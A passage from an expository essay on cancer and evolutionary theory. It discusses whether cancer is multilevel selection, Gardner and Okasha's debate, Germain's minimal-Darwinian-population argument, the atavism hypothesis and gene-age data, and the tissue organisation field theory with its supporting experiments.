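| Somatic, within bodies | ε | Mutant and normal somatic cells in the same body | +0.45 |

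The first value means that animals that inherit the mutation have fewer offspring, so the mutation's share of the germline falls by one percentage point per generation. The last value is very large. A tissue would reach it if mutant cells grew from 10% of the total to 55%, and the example assumes that this happens in the average body. How much that growth contributes to evolution depends on ε.

| ε, the somatic share of reproductive value | Germline contribution | Somatic contribution | Total change |
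|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.0050 | +0.2250 | +0.2200 |
| 0.01 | −0.0099 | +0.0045 | −0.0054 |
| 0.000001 | −0.0100 | +0.00000045 | −0.0100 |
| 0 | −0.0100 | 0 | −0.0100 |

With these numbers, the two pressures balance when somatic cells hold about 2% of the reproductive value. Below that, selection removes the mutation however well it does inside bodies. As ε approaches zero, both somatic terms vanish and only the germline terms remain. The cancer cells still multiply faster than their neighbours, and the covariance inside the body is still 0.45, but that covariance is multiplied by a number close to zero.

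The third term can be positive in real animals. The mutations that spread among men's sperm-producing stem cells but harm the men's children involve a conflict between levels in Gardner's sense, so the theory does not rule out conflict inside a body by definition.

The biologist Charles Goodnight objected that cancer cells multiply and pass on their traits, so their spread must count as selection within the individual. He said Gardner had missed this by assigning fitness only to whole organisms. In *More on the genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner replied that cancer cells have no reproductive value because their lines end with the body, not because they are cells, since germline cells are cells too. The first term, selection between animals, still explains why bodies have defences. Cancer can lower the number of offspring an animal leaves, so this selection favours better defences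 without any contribution from selection among somatic cells.

The size of ε depends on the species, and in humans it is close to zero. In planarians and *Hydra*, which lack a separate germline, a mutant stem cell may well have descendants in later individuals, so a cell could cheat in the same sense as the ant. The examples that Howe and colleagues collected therefore limit both the argument and the theory it attacks.

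### Okasha's three criticisms

Okasha finds the argument powerful but not decisive. He and Gardner debated it in two letters published in 2024.

Okasha first objected that the theory is a doubtful standard for judging cancer, because it covers only genetic inheritance, whereas biologists have applied multilevel selection to cases that do not involve genes. Gardner answered that he had excluded cancer only "in the strict sense of the genetical theory", and had presented Price's covariance as a more general theory of selection. Okasha replied that cancer may then count as multilevel selection in some other legitimate sense, which makes the disagreement look verbal.

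The second criticism was that if the spread of cancer cells within a body is not selection, then Nowell's model of clonal evolution, the standard account of how tumours develop, must be wrong. Gardner denied that this follows. He wrote that competition among the cell lines in a tumour has its own covariance and counts as selection even in the strict genetical sense, although it adds nothing to the total across generations. Okasha pointed out that Gardner had written the opposite in 2015, when he said the growth of cancerous tissue "cannot correspond to selection in the strict sense". The change barely weakens Gardner's argument, though, because the objection to the cheating view depends only on the near-zero weight.

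Okasha's last criticism extended the argument from cells in a body to organisms in a species. Most species die out without giving rise to new ones, so the organisms in them are dead ends too. By Gardner's reasoning, selection should not act on these organisms, yet it plainly does. Gardner answered, as before, that selection within a doomed species is real but does not affect the long-term trend across the wider group of species. Okasha replied that this answer, too, depends on the revised position.

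The third criticism also shows that a process can be selection, and can matter while it lasts, even if it has no distant future. When a trait spreads through a species that later dies out, its spread still explains what those animals looked like. Somatic evolution likewise explains why a patient's tumour resists a drug, whatever happens to the tumour's genes afterwards.

### One process or two

In his reply, Okasha wrote that the dispute centres on the difference between one process of selection at two levels and two separate processes, and that this difference probably explains Gardner's change of position. In a single process of multilevel selection, both levels contribute to one evolutionary change. In the example, cheats gained 0.15 within groups and lost 0.05 between them, and both numbers went into the same total, the share of cheats among the young. If there are two separate processes,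 each has its own total.

Cancer is of the second type. One process changes the share of mutant cells in a person's colon over years or decades, while the other changes the share of cancer-prone genes in the human population over many generations. The two changes can't be added together, but each process affects the other. Tumours that kill animals before or during their reproductive years favour genes for better defences, and those defences then alter which mutant cells can spread in the next generation.

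Athena Aktipis and Carlo Maley, two leading advocates of the cheating view, now accept this. They co-wrote the 2025 essay by Laplane and colleagues, which states that cancer is generally not multilevel selection in Price's strong sense. The essay treats selection on cells and selection on organisms as independent with respect to cancer susceptibility.

It finds better examples of the single process at lower levels. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have their own DNA and copy themselves inside the cell. Some mutants copy themselves faster but do less for the cell, so within the same population of cells, selection among mitochondria favours them while selection among cells works against them. A rare benign kidney tumour called a renal oncocytoma may be an example of this conflict. Its cells are swollen with mutant mitochondria, and the excess seems to hinder them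 from evolving into cancers.

The two-process view also explains imperfect defences differently. In the single-process view, bodies get cancer partly because selection among cells works against selection among bodies. If only selection on organisms shapes the defences, the explanation must lie in chance, mutation or the organism's other needs, none of which requires cells to have interests opposed to the body's. Laplane and colleagues cite some evidence that mutations in *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, which raise the risk of cancer, are also associated with greater fertility. A prey animal might likewise gain more from a fast metabolism that helps it outrun predators than it loses from the extra mutations that metabolism causes. Predators and infections also kill many animals before a tumour would, which weakens selection for better defences.

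### Okasha's appeal to the history of bodies

Okasha's main defence of the cheating view, which Gardner's letter did not address, relies on how multicellular life began. Cancer cells today leave no descendants in later bodies, but cells in the earliest bodies may have done so. If Leo Buss was right, some features of development evolved because they curbed competition among cell lines that could still reach the next generation. Selection on cells and selection on groups would then have been parts of a single process that produced the body's controls. Davies and Lineweaver (2011) propose an alternative premise, that cancer is a reversion to an early form of multicellular life. Okasha argues that if either premise is true, there is good reason to describe cancer as a conflict between levels.

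Buss's claim that many cell lines in early bodies could enter the germline is plausible, since this is still true of sponges, *Hydra* and planarians. It is less clear that competition among these cell lines was severe enough to shape development, as he also claims, because biologists have documented few conflicts among cells in these animals today.

The age of the defences does not show whether they evolved to suppress uncooperative cells or to regulate growth and tissue repair. Aktipis and Nesse (2013), in *Evolutionary foundations for cancer biology*, attribute DNA repair, checks on cell division and apoptosis to the need of early cell societies to suppress or kill cells that did not cooperate. Laplane and colleagues cite work that dates many tumour suppressor genes to the origin of multicellular life. But a group of cells would also need such controls to grow to the right size and replace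 damaged parts, so we would expect the genes to be that old under either explanation.

Even if Buss was right, his account would explain where the defences came from, not what a cancer cell gains today. In lineages with a separate germline, selection on whole animals has maintained and modified those defences ever since. The reversion premise is more contested, but it would support Okasha more strongly, because the cancer cell's own behaviour, and not only the body's response, would then date from a time when cell lines could outlast the body. Okasha needs only one of the two premises, but without either, his historical argument fails and "conflict" can only mean that two processes affect each other.

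### Cancers that outlive their hosts

A few cancers can survive the death of their original host by spreading to other animals as living cells. The tumour cells descend from an animal that may have died long ago, not from the animal they are growing in.

- Canine transmissible venereal tumour passes between dogs mainly during mating. It began in a single animal several thousand years ago and now occurs around the world.
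- Devil facial tumour disease spreads when Tasmanian devils bite one another. Observers first recorded it in north-eastern Tasmania in 1996, and it has since reached most of the island. In 2006 Anne-Maree Pearse and Kate Swift proposed that the cells themselves were moving between devils. In 2016 researchers reported a second transmissible cancer in the species, with a separate origin.
- Leukaemia-like cancers spread among clams, mussels and other bivalves. Researchers reported several independent lineages in 2016, and in 2019 they traced one lineage through two species of mussel, in South America and Europe.

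Transmissible cancer cells have reproductive value, so the argument that cancer is an evolutionary dead end does not apply to them. Gardner does not count them as cheats, because he regards the devil tumour as a separate, parasitic individual, perhaps a species of its own, and no longer as a rebellion of the host's tissues. Laplane and colleagues similarly compare such tumours to Cape honeybee workers, which can invade other colonies and reproduce there. Such parasites are often close relatives of their hosts, which may help them get past defences against outsiders.

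Gardner's classification fits a transmissible dog tumour better after it has spread through many dogs than when it first arose in one. The original tumour consisted of the first dog's own cells, and it presumably spread within that dog through the same kind of local advantage as any other cancer. Its future depended on whether its cells could reach another dog and survive there. Any cancer might in principle do the same, and a few have survived in laboratory cultures long after the patient died. Gardner therefore allows that the reproductive value of cancer cells may be negligible rather than exactly zero. Biologists know of so few transmissible cancers that this concession hardly changes the calculation.

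### Whether "cheat" explains anything

Calling an egg-laying ant a cheat implies that she lays eggs because earlier ants with the same tendency left more offspring. A colon cell that has lost a tumour suppressor has no such history. Calling the cell a cheat describes what it does to its neighbours, and it spreads because it divides faster. Aktipis and colleagues do not require a history of cheating, so the objection does not affect their definition. The objection does rule out the stronger claim that cancer cells carry a history of successful cheating.

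In a bee population, a gene that helps workers evade policing can spread over generations and favour better policing in response. Ordinary cancers cannot take part in such an arms race. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic can infect the next patient, but a tumour's resistance to a drug is lost when the patient dies. Rosenheim (2018) concludes that people should win the contest with cancer in the long run, because medical knowledge accumulates while each cancer's genetic adaptations are lost.

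Calling a mutant clone a "cheat" can still help explain its growth during the shorter life of a tumour. In the IGF-II experiments, the non-producers succeeded because of what other cells contributed, and the researchers could test this by removing the contributors. The same test can apply to a tumour and the healthy tissue around it. "Cheat" identifies the cause of a clone's growth if the clone grows faster only while its normal neighbours restrain their own growth or supply it. If it would grow just as fast among cells like itself, calling it a cheat tells us only that it divides more.

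## The view that tumours run on rules healthy cells already have

A clone that divides too often soon runs short of oxygen, and it becomes a cancer only if its cells can invade other tissue. Many tumours survive the shortage and invade, and some also survive the drugs doctors use against them. The usual evolutionary account attributes these abilities to mutation and selection inside the tumour. Some biologists and philosophers think instead that healthy cells already have nearly all of these abilities, and that cancer mutations mostly change when and where cells use them.

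### Germain's argument from Darwinian populations

Germain starts from a distinction that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith made in 2009. Many populations, including the cells of a body, meet the basic conditions for natural selection, but selection often achieves little in them. Godfrey-Smith calls a population that meets only these conditions a minimal Darwinian population. In a paradigm Darwinian population, small improvements build on one another over many rounds, which can produce something as complex as an eye. Germain compares tumours with healthy tissue on the features that distinguish these two kinds of population.

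| Feature | What favours cumulative evolution | Germain's assessment of tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Variation and inheritance | Plenty of variation, copied faithfully | Plenty of variation, with copying that is poor but good enough |
| Effects of small changes | Similar cells do about equally well | Probably less predictable than in healthy cells, whose normal states evolution has made robust |
| Source of success | A cell's own traits matter more than its location | Location and outside signals still matter a great deal |
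| Share of cells that can found lasting lines | Most of them | Very small in some cancers, large in others |
| Mutual dependence | Cells compete as separate units | Cells share blood vessels and rely on healthy cells nearby |

The fourth row varies most. In myeloid leukaemia, a few stem cells keep the disease going and the other cells soon stop dividing, so a useful mutation in one of the others disappears with that cell. Melanoma probably has no such hierarchy and comes closer to a paradigm population. Germain concludes that tumours are minimal Darwinian populations and predicts that they will not evolve complex adaptations.

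Germain uses the threespine stickleback to show what a complex adaptation looks like. Marine sticklebacks have up to 36 armour plates on each side, but populations that moved into fresh water have very few. Variants at four places in the genome reduce the number of plates, and each has some effect by itself. One fish would almost never acquire all four by chance, but selection makes the combination likely because each variant can spread through the population before the next arises.

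Germain finds little of this in the best-known abilities of cancer cells. A damaged cell can escape self-destruction by losing the activity of p53. One mutation is often enough, even though the cell has two copies of the gene, because some mutant forms of the protein disable the normal one. Tumour cells can hide from part of the immune system by losing HLA molecules, which display protein fragments on the cell surface for immune cells to inspect. If tumours and immune cells adapted to each other in repeated rounds, tumours should shrink and regrow, but solid tumours generally keep growing.

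Drug resistance looks like a better candidate, but cells can acquire it in simple ways too. Many drugs kill dividing cells, so a resting cell survives them. Other tumour cells switch on pumps that some healthy cells use to expel toxic chemicals. Still others lose the molecule the drug attacks. In some patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia, researchers found the resistance mutations in samples taken before treatment.

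In each case, the healthy cell's wiring is a better explanation than selection for why the ability appeared. Germain concedes that resistance to several drugs in succession can be cumulative, and that the whole set of changes that turns a normal cell into a cancer cell can be too, at least in cancers without a stem-cell hierarchy. The second concession is large, because it is the combination of changes that makes a cancer dangerous.

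### The reply from Lean and Plutynski

Lean and Plutynski (2015), in *The evolution of failure*, deny that the number of steps decides whether a trait is an adaptation. In some butterflies, one mutation of large effect produced much of the resemblance to another species, and smaller mutations then refined it. They also think Germain looks at too small a unit. Losing p53 takes one step, but a tumour's growth and spread depend on many changes, which may occur in different cells. If malignant growth needs three gene products, three cell lines could each make one and share it.

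They also treat whole tumours as units of selection. In their view, a tumour reproduces when it seeds metastases, and tumours with more varied or better integrated cells may seed more of them. They note that breast cancer metastases keep patterns of gene activity similar to those of the original tumour, so the new tumours inherit something from the old one. Thomas and colleagues, by contrast, assume that tumours do not reproduce in this way.

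There is little evidence for selection among whole tumours. Metastases would resemble the original tumour whether or not the resemblance helped them spread, because they descend from its cells. A patient's disease also includes very few generations of tumours, so improvements have little time to accumulate. A reviewer objected that Lean and Plutynski had to show that selection favoured these traits because they benefited the tumour as a whole. Lean and Plutynski answered that a present benefit to the whole tumour is enough, whatever the trait's origin. Much of the disagreement with Germain is therefore about what counts as an adaptation.

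The two sides mostly agree on where the abilities come from. Lean and Plutynski write that most adaptations of complex tumours are by-products of the body's evolutionary history. This fits Capp and colleagues' point that a cancer lasts for few cell generations. *Evolutionary perspective of cancer* (Arnal, Ujvari and colleagues, 2015) explains that in so short a time, mutations can easily break mechanisms but rarely build new ones.

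### How a tumour gets a blood supply

Oxygen spreads only about 0.2 mm from a blood vessel into the surrounding tissue, so a growing clump of cells soon needs new vessels. Healthy tissue grows them using a protein called HIF-1.

1. Cells constantly make one half of HIF-1, called HIF-1α. When oxygen is plentiful, enzymes use some of it to put a chemical tag on HIF-1α, and the cell destroys the tagged protein within minutes.
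2. In a crowded or injured area, oxygen runs low and the enzymes slow down. Untagged HIF-1α accumulates, joins its partner protein and switches on a set of genes.
3. One of these genes codes for VEGF, a growth factor that the cell releases. VEGF spreads outwards and becomes more dilute with distance.
4. Cells in the walls of nearby vessels have receptors for VEGF. Some of them move towards the higher concentration while others divide behind them, and together they form a sprout.
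5. Sprouts join up and begin to carry blood. Oxygen rises, the enzymes tag HIF-1α again, and the release of VEGF falls.

No cell in this sequence needs information about the shape of the tissue or the route of the new vessel. In a wound, the cells stop dividing once they have closed the gap, so the blood supply catches up and the process ends. In a tumour, the cells keep dividing and outgrow each new supply. Arnal and colleagues point out that the new vessels also carry blood poorly because their layout is abnormal. Oxygen therefore stays low in parts of the tumour, and the cells there keep releasing VEGF. In most clear-cell kidney cancers, the cells have lost the protein that recognises the tag, so they release VEGF even when they have enough oxygen.

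This mechanism helps with a problem Germain raised. A new vessel feeds a whole region, so a cell that attracts one gains little over the neighbours it competes with, and selection among those cells would only weakly favour this ability. If every oxygen-starved cell already releases VEGF, the ability does not have to evolve within the tumour. Lean and Plutynski reply that mutations in several cell lines, amplified by feedback from the surrounding tissue, bring about the full growth of vessels. Selection on such mutations could well affect how much VEGF a tumour releases, but healthy cells already have the response itself.

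### Movement and invasion

Most cancers start in epithelium, the sheets of cells that cover the body's surfaces and line its organs. Cells in a healthy sheet grip one another and have a distinct top and bottom. At the edge of a wound, signals from the damaged tissue make some of them loosen their grip, lose that orientation and crawl. Biologists call the full change the epithelial–mesenchymal transition, which also happens as an embryo forms. Meanwhile, fibroblasts move into the wound and release enzymes that cut and rebuild the matrix, which opens space for new cells. Once the gap closes, the signals fade and the moving cells settle back into a sheet.

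Tumour cells respond to the same signals, and they also release growth factors that attract fibroblasts and immune cells. These cells release more growth signals and cut paths through the matrix, as they would in a wound. The signals continue because the tumour keeps growing. Melanoma arises from pigment cells, which descend from cells that travel long distances through the embryo. Germain cites evidence that invading melanoma cells reactivate that migration programme.

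In one experiment, researchers implanted mice with human prostate cells that had begun to change towards cancer, together with fibroblasts, a type of helper cell. Tumours grown with fibroblasts from prostate cancers were 500 times as large as those grown with fibroblasts from normal prostates. Lean and Plutynski read this as a sign that tumour cells and fibroblasts evolve together. The result shows that fibroblasts from a tumour behave differently from normal ones, but a lasting response to the tumour's signals could explain the difference just as well as evolution could.

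A cancer may start to spread without selection. On the older account, cells that can move gain an advantage late, when food in the original tumour runs out. Arnal and colleagues cite newer studies in which tumour cells became mobile early, and add that the change may be phenotypic plasticity, meaning that cells with the same genes behave differently in different conditions. A later mutation could make the behaviour permanent.

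### How small a change is enough

If healthy cells already have most of the abilities, a small change in a growth rule may be enough to start a tumour. Suppose that in each round a cell either divides, with probability *p*, or leaves the dividing population by dying or maturing. The expected number of dividing cells after *n* rounds, starting from one, is

(2*p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.50, gains and losses balance, so the expected number stays at 1. With *p* = 0.51, the expected number grows by 2% per round and reaches about 1,020 after 350 rounds (1.02^350). If a round takes a week, that is a little under seven years.

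That average hides a great deal of luck. Let *q* be the probability that the line eventually dies out. It dies out if the first cell leaves the dividing population, or if that cell divides and the lines of both daughters die out, so

*q* = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *q*².

For *p* above one half, the solution is *q* = (1 − *p*) / *p*, which gives 0.49 / 0.51, or about 96%.

| Chance of dividing | Expected cells after 350 rounds | Chance that the clone still exists | Average size if it does |
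|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | about 0.6% | about 180 |
| 0.51 | about 1,020 | about 4% | about 26,000 |

A mutation that changes the outcome of one cell decision in a hundred therefore usually disappears, but in a few cases it produces a large clone. This calculation assumes the clone has unlimited space. Real clones face crowding and competition, and many stop growing long before they could become a tumour.

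### Tumours in a computer

Simulations can include space and oxygen, which the simple sum leaves out. In *Tumor morphology and phenotypic evolution driven by selective pressure from the microenvironment*, Anderson, Weaver and colleagues (2006) placed virtual cells on a grid. Each cell used oxygen, released an enzyme that broke down the matrix around it, and tended to move towards denser matrix. It could divide if it had room, and it died if oxygen fell too low. Mutation gave a cell a new set of traits, chosen at random from a fixed stock, so some cells moved more or divided faster than others.

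With plenty of oxygen and an even matrix, the simulated tumour grew as a smooth-edged mass in which aggressive and milder cells lived side by side. With little oxygen or a patchy matrix, a few aggressive clones took over and the tumour grew fingers into the surrounding tissue. The programmers had written no rule for forming fingers. Selection mattered in this model, but only by picking among traits the programmers had supplied, which is close to the role Germain gives it in real tumours.

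*A spatial model predicts that dispersal and cell turnover limit intratumour heterogeneity* (Waclaw, Bozic and colleagues, 2015) used even simpler rules. A cell divided only if a neighbouring site was free, cells could die, and occasionally a new cell moved a short distance and started a separate clump. Without that movement, only cells near the surface had room to divide, so growth was slow. Short moves created many small clumps, each with its own surface, and the tumour grew much faster. Movement and cell death also opened up space inside the tumour, so the descendants of one cell with a slight growth advantage could replace the rest within a realistic time.

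In both models, local rules are enough to produce tumour-like growth. The modellers wrote those rules themselves, so the models cannot show where real cells got theirs.

### Cancer as a return to early life

An atavism is a trait of distant ancestors that reappears in a living animal, such as a hind limb on a whale. Davies and Lineweaver's reversion hypothesis is that cancer is an atavism. They think the first animals were loose colonies of only partly specialised cells, much like tumours, and that evolution later added new genetic controls on top of the existing ones. When damage disables the newer controls, the older ones take over. Davies compares this to a computer that starts in "safe mode" after a crash, according to Inside Science's *Cancer is a Militant “Safe Mode” in Body’s Operating System, Physicists Suggest* (2013).

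Supporters disagree about how far back in evolution cancer cells revert. Mark Vincent describes cancer as a survival programme from single-celled life. In 2021 Davies, Lineweaver, Kimberly Bussey and Anneke Blackburn refined the hypothesis into the serial atavism model. *Is Cancer Metabolism an Atavism?* (2024) explains that in this model cells regress through several evolutionary stages as the cancer progresses, rather than in one jump.

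The main argument for reversion is that cancers are alike. Tumours in different people and organs divide without limit, resist damage, have unstable genomes and ferment sugar even when oxygen is available. Vincent thinks it would be a huge coincidence if each tumour evolved these traits independently, whereas one old programme would produce them all at once. However, similar conditions can select for similar traits, and cells built the same way also have the same weak points. *Cancer adaptations* (2017) suggests that reversion and fresh evolution may be two ends of a continuum, with different cancers in between.

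In both Germain's view and the reversion hypothesis, a cancer's abilities existed before the cancer. Germain explains them using only the wiring of a present-day cell. Under the reversion hypothesis, the abilities also belong together as a programme that dates from an early stage of life, and both of these additional claims need evidence.

### Objections to the reversion hypothesis

Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu (2024), in *Critically assessing atavism, an evolution-centered and deterministic hypothesis on cancer*, doubt that a disused programme could last a billion years. Bacteria in evolution experiments can lose unused genes quickly, and fish that live in dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes. A programme that ran only in tumours would not benefit the animal's offspring, so selection would not have kept it working.

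ASU News' *Challenging the standard model of cancer* (2021) gives the supporters' answer, which is that in the serial model evolution has kept the old functions for purposes such as embryo development and wound healing. Selection for those purposes would preserve the genes, but Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu ask what is atavistic about a tumour using genes that healthy animals use in every generation. The supporters' answer meets the first objection by bringing the hypothesis very close to Germain's view.

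A second objection is that there may be no intact older layer for a cancer to uncover, because evolution may have altered the old genes themselves. Studies of whole genomes suggest that multicellular life arose largely by reusing parts that single-celled ancestors already had. In one experiment, researchers replaced a single-celled green alga's retinoblastoma protein with that of a colonial relative, and the alga began to form colonies.

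Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu also find the idea of a "program" too vague to test, since its supporters have not specified which genes belong to it or what turns it on, though gene age can at least be measured.

### The ages of genes active in tumours

Biologists estimate a gene's age by checking which species have a version of it. A gene shared by animals, plants and bacteria probably existed in their common ancestor, while one found only in vertebrates is probably much younger. In 2010 Tomislav Domazet-Lošo and Diethard Tautz applied this method to genes involved in cancer and found that many dated from either the first cells or the origin of animals. Bioinformatic studies by Anna Trigos and colleagues later suggested that genes that arose with animals normally restrain older ones. *The “Selfish Cell”*, a review of cell metabolism, calls this a "brake".

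*Evolutionary Transcriptomics of Cancer Development* (2025) applies a single index to 5,057 samples of carcinoma and 498 of healthy tissue. The transcriptome age index is the average age rank of a sample's genes, weighted by their activity:

index = sum of (age rank × activity) / sum of activity,

where the oldest genes have rank 1. As an invented example, take three genes with ranks 1, 5 and 8. If their activities in healthy tissue are 50, 30 and 20, the index is 3.6. If the activities in a tumour are 70, 20 and 10, the index is 2.5. In the real data, carcinomas consistently had lower values than healthy tissue, so older genes accounted for more of their activity.

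A lower index fits reversion, but fast growth could also produce it. The genes for copying DNA and making proteins are among the oldest, because every cell needs them, and any fast-growing tissue uses them heavily. The index also falls when young genes become less active, as they might in a cell that has stopped doing its specialised job.

Alexander Vinogradov and Olga Anatskaya designed a test in 2025 to separate these possibilities. *Cancer as an evolutionary reversal*, an enthusiastic commentary by Klement (2026), describes their method. They used gene activity in more than 18,000 single cells to give each cell three scores: the activity of genes from the era of single-celled life relative to all other genes, resemblance to embryonic stem cells, and activity linked to cell division. They then used a statistical model to predict each cell's type from all three scores together, which shows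 what each score adds to the prediction when the other two are held constant.

In 18 comparisons of normal stem cells with specialised cells, the stem-cell score predicted the cell type every time, and the ancient-gene score generally did not. In 20 comparisons of cancer cells with normal cells, or of metastatic with primary cancer cells, the ancient-gene score was a significant predictor every time, while the stem-cell score was a positive predictor only once.

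This is the best evidence so far that the shift towards old genes is more than a by-product of cell division or a return to an embryonic state, but it is weaker evidence for an ancestral programme. A score for cell division may not capture everything that growing cells do, such as making more protein. More importantly, the model tested ancient genes against an embryonic signature but not against a wound-healing one. A test on healing tissue would show whether normal repair also raises the ancient-gene score. The result also comes from one team, and others need to confirm it.

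Other recent work counts against the idea that old genes are inactive until cancer activates them. *Global chromatin reorganization and regulation of genes with specific evolutionary ages* (2025) examined how DNA packaging and gene activity change as cells specialise and as colorectal cancer develops. Genes from single-celled ancestors were more active than younger ones, and they formed connected clusters in every cell type and state examined. Cancer may still change how cells regulate these genes.

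Vinogradov and Anatskaya themselves found a counterexample. *Polyploid giant cancer cells (PGCC)* (2025) examines cancer cells that carry extra copies of the genome. Ancient genes were more active in ordinary cancer cells with extra copies than in those with the usual two. Some tumours also produce giant cells after radiation or chemotherapy, which can help the cancer return. According to Klement, in 13 of 15 experiments newly formed giant cells turned ancient genes down for a time and turned up genes from the multicellular era, including genes for communication between cells. Their later descendants returned to the usual cancer pattern.

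This detour makes more sense if a stressed cancer cell can use any response its genome still supports, whether the genes involved are old or young. A one-way return to earlier evolutionary states does not predict it. Okasha's appeal to reversion needs the stronger claim that the cancer cell's behaviour as a whole is ancestral. Gene ages alone cannot establish that, because a cell can use very old genes in a recent arrangement.

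## The view that cancer is a failure of tissue organisation

Germain and the supporters of the reversion hypothesis disagree about how old a cancer cell's abilities are, but both look for the source of those abilities inside the cell. A smaller group of biologists thinks the fault lies in the tissue. *Cancer research and the mainstream of biology* (2025) recalls that David Smithers compared cancer to a traffic jam about sixty years ago. Every car in a jam may work perfectly, so studying engines will not explain why the cars aren't moving.

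Tissue strongly affects the cells in it. Most organs combine an epithelium with stroma, the supporting tissue of matrix, fibroblasts, fat cells, blood vessels and immune cells. *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer* (Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers joined the outer skin of a chick embryo to deeper tissue from another part of its body. Skin from the foot grew feathers when joined to deep tissue from a wing, and skin from any part of the body grew scales when joined to deep tissue from a foot.

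### The tissue organisation field theory

Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein of Tufts University proposed the tissue organisation field theory in 1999. Its first premise is that all cells divide and move by default, so biologists need to explain why a cell rests, not why it divides. Its second premise is that cancer is a fault in how a tissue develops and maintains itself. A "field" here is a region of tissue whose cells and matrix together determine its structure.

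On this theory, a carcinogen or a long-lasting injury disturbs the exchange of signals and forces between epithelium and stroma. The tissue then restrains its cells less, so they begin to divide and move. Their growth disorders the tissue further, which weakens the restraint even more. Sonnenschein and Soto (2020), in *Over a century of cancer research*, contrast this theory with the standard view, which they call the somatic mutation theory.

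| | Mutation theory | Tissue organisation field theory |
|---|---|---|
| What a normal cell does without signals | Rests | Divides and moves |
| What a carcinogen damages | A cell's DNA | The exchange between epithelium and stroma |
| Where the cells of a new tumour come from | One mutated cell | Many cells |
| Role of mutations | Cause | By-product |
| Whether a tumour can become normal tissue | No, because the mutations remain | Yes, if the tissue recovers its structure |

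The middle column is an opponent's summary. Most researchers who emphasise mutations have accepted since the 1990s that stroma can help or hinder a tumour.

The third row counts against the tissue theory. Nowell's evidence from enzyme variants showed that most tumours descend from one cell. Huang and colleagues reply that any group of cells has a common ancestor if one looks back far enough. That is true, but it does not explain why tumour cells share mutations that the healthy cells around them lack.

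Solid implants are easier for the tissue theory to explain. Some chemically inert materials cause tumours in animals when researchers implant them as rods, but not when they inject the same mass as powder. A rod disrupts the tissue around it without reacting with DNA. A defender of the mutation theory can answer that the rod causes prolonged inflammation, which damages DNA and makes cells divide. The experiments show that an object's shape can affect whether a tumour forms, but not whether it does so by disrupting tissue or by causing mutations.

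### Whether cells divide by default

Animal cells in a dish usually stop dividing without growth factors, but Parr (2012), in *The default state of the cell*, suggests that this need not mean rest is their default. The protein Ras helps to control division in both yeast and animals. In yeast it responds to the cell's own nutrition and stress, while in animals it also relays signals from growth-factor receptors. Parr proposes that animals evolved by adding growth-factor control to a circuit that had previously run without it. Growth factors would then permit division rather than drive it.

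Removing the growth factor stops division under either interpretation. A mutant *KRAS* gene, which makes an overactive form of Ras, can likewise be seen as an accelerator or a broken brake. Parr therefore sees no conflict between the idea that cells divide by default and an important role for mutations.

The philosophers Baptiste Bedessem and Stéphanie Ruphy argued in 2015 that mutations and tissue disruption are two compatible routes to cancer. Montévil and Pocheville, who support the tissue theory, reply in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Cancer Galaxy* (2017) that theories with opposite default states cannot both be true of the same cell. But they also point out that Hanahan and Weinberg's first paper on the hallmarks of cancer, a leading statement of the mutation theory, describes normal cells as needing signals both to divide and to stay at rest. The mutation theory may therefore have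 no fixed default state. If so, its defenders could accept Soto and Sonnenschein's first premise and still hold that mutations start most cancers.

### Tumour cells in healthy surroundings

The two theories differ more clearly in what they predict when a tumour cell moves into healthy tissue. If its mutations make it malignant, it should stay malignant. In several experiments, such cells stopped being malignant, which biologists call normalisation.

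In the 1970s Beatrice Mintz's group injected cells from teratocarcinomas, tumours that resemble disordered embryos, into very early mouse embryos. The mice that developed had descendants of the tumour cells in most of their organs but no cancer. Researchers had originally produced those tumours by implanting normal mouse embryos under the outer covering of a testicle.

The reverse experiment limits what the first one shows. If a normal embryo in the wrong place can become a teratocarcinoma, the tumour may not need a mutation, so its return to normal in an embryo is less surprising than it would be for a colon cancer with several driver mutations.

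A more demanding test used liver cancer cells. A mass injected directly into a liver grew into a tumour. The same number of cells injected into the spleen reached the liver through the blood as scattered single cells and formed no tumour. According to Huang and colleagues, these cells touched healthy liver cells on all sides and became part of the liver's normal structure. Researchers have reported similar results for melanoma cells and for breast cancer cells in healthy mammary tissue.

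Normalisation also happens in patients. Neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of immature nerve cells, sometimes matures into nerve tissue that no longer divides. Sonnenschein and Soto attribute this to signals from supporting cells in the tumour's stroma.

These cases show that a malignant cell can return to normal behaviour, but not how often this happens. In metastasis, some tumour cells survive and grow in healthy organs. The transmissible tumours of dogs and Tasmanian devils have repeatedly grown in the healthy tissue of new animals. The liver experiment suggests that outcomes may differ partly because healthy neighbouring cells can restrain an isolated tumour cell but not a large group.

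### Which tissue the carcinogen has to reach

Soto and Sonnenschein's most direct test separated the two parts of a rat's mammary gland, the epithelium and the fatty stroma. In *The stroma as a crucial target in rat mammary gland carcinogenesis*, Maffini, Soto and colleagues (2004) removed the epithelium from the glands of young rats and left the stroma in place. A month later they injected some of the rats with NMU, a chemical that damages DNA and causes mammary cancer. Five days after that, they put 50,000 epithelial cells into each cleared gland, having treated some of these cells with NMU in a dish. NMU breaks down quickly, so little or none of the injected dose would have remained by then. They followed the rats for up to nine months.

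| Stroma | Epithelial cells | Rats with growths |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | Untreated | 10 of 13 |
| Treated | Treated | 6 of 8 |
| Untreated | Treated | 0 of 10 |
| Untreated | Untreated | 0 of 6 |

Every growth came from the epithelium, but growths appeared only where the stroma had been exposed to the carcinogen. Some of the growths were not cancers. About 54% of the rats in the first group and 25% in the second had carcinomas.

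The team also looked for a mutation in a *ras* gene that many researchers believed caused these tumours. The mutation was missing from 2 of 11 growths in the first group and 1 of 6 in the second, but was present in every sample of untreated stroma. This is good evidence that the mutation is neither necessary nor sufficient for these tumours. These results do not rule out other mutations, and the test showed only whether some cells in a sample carried the mutation, not how many.

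The main result calls for caution for two reasons. The team injected NMU into the abdomen, so the chemical reached the whole rat, including its immune system and hormone glands, any of which could have influenced the transplanted cells. The team had also grown the epithelial cells in dishes, where cells often acquire chromosome damage, so the treated stroma may have helped cells that had already begun to change.

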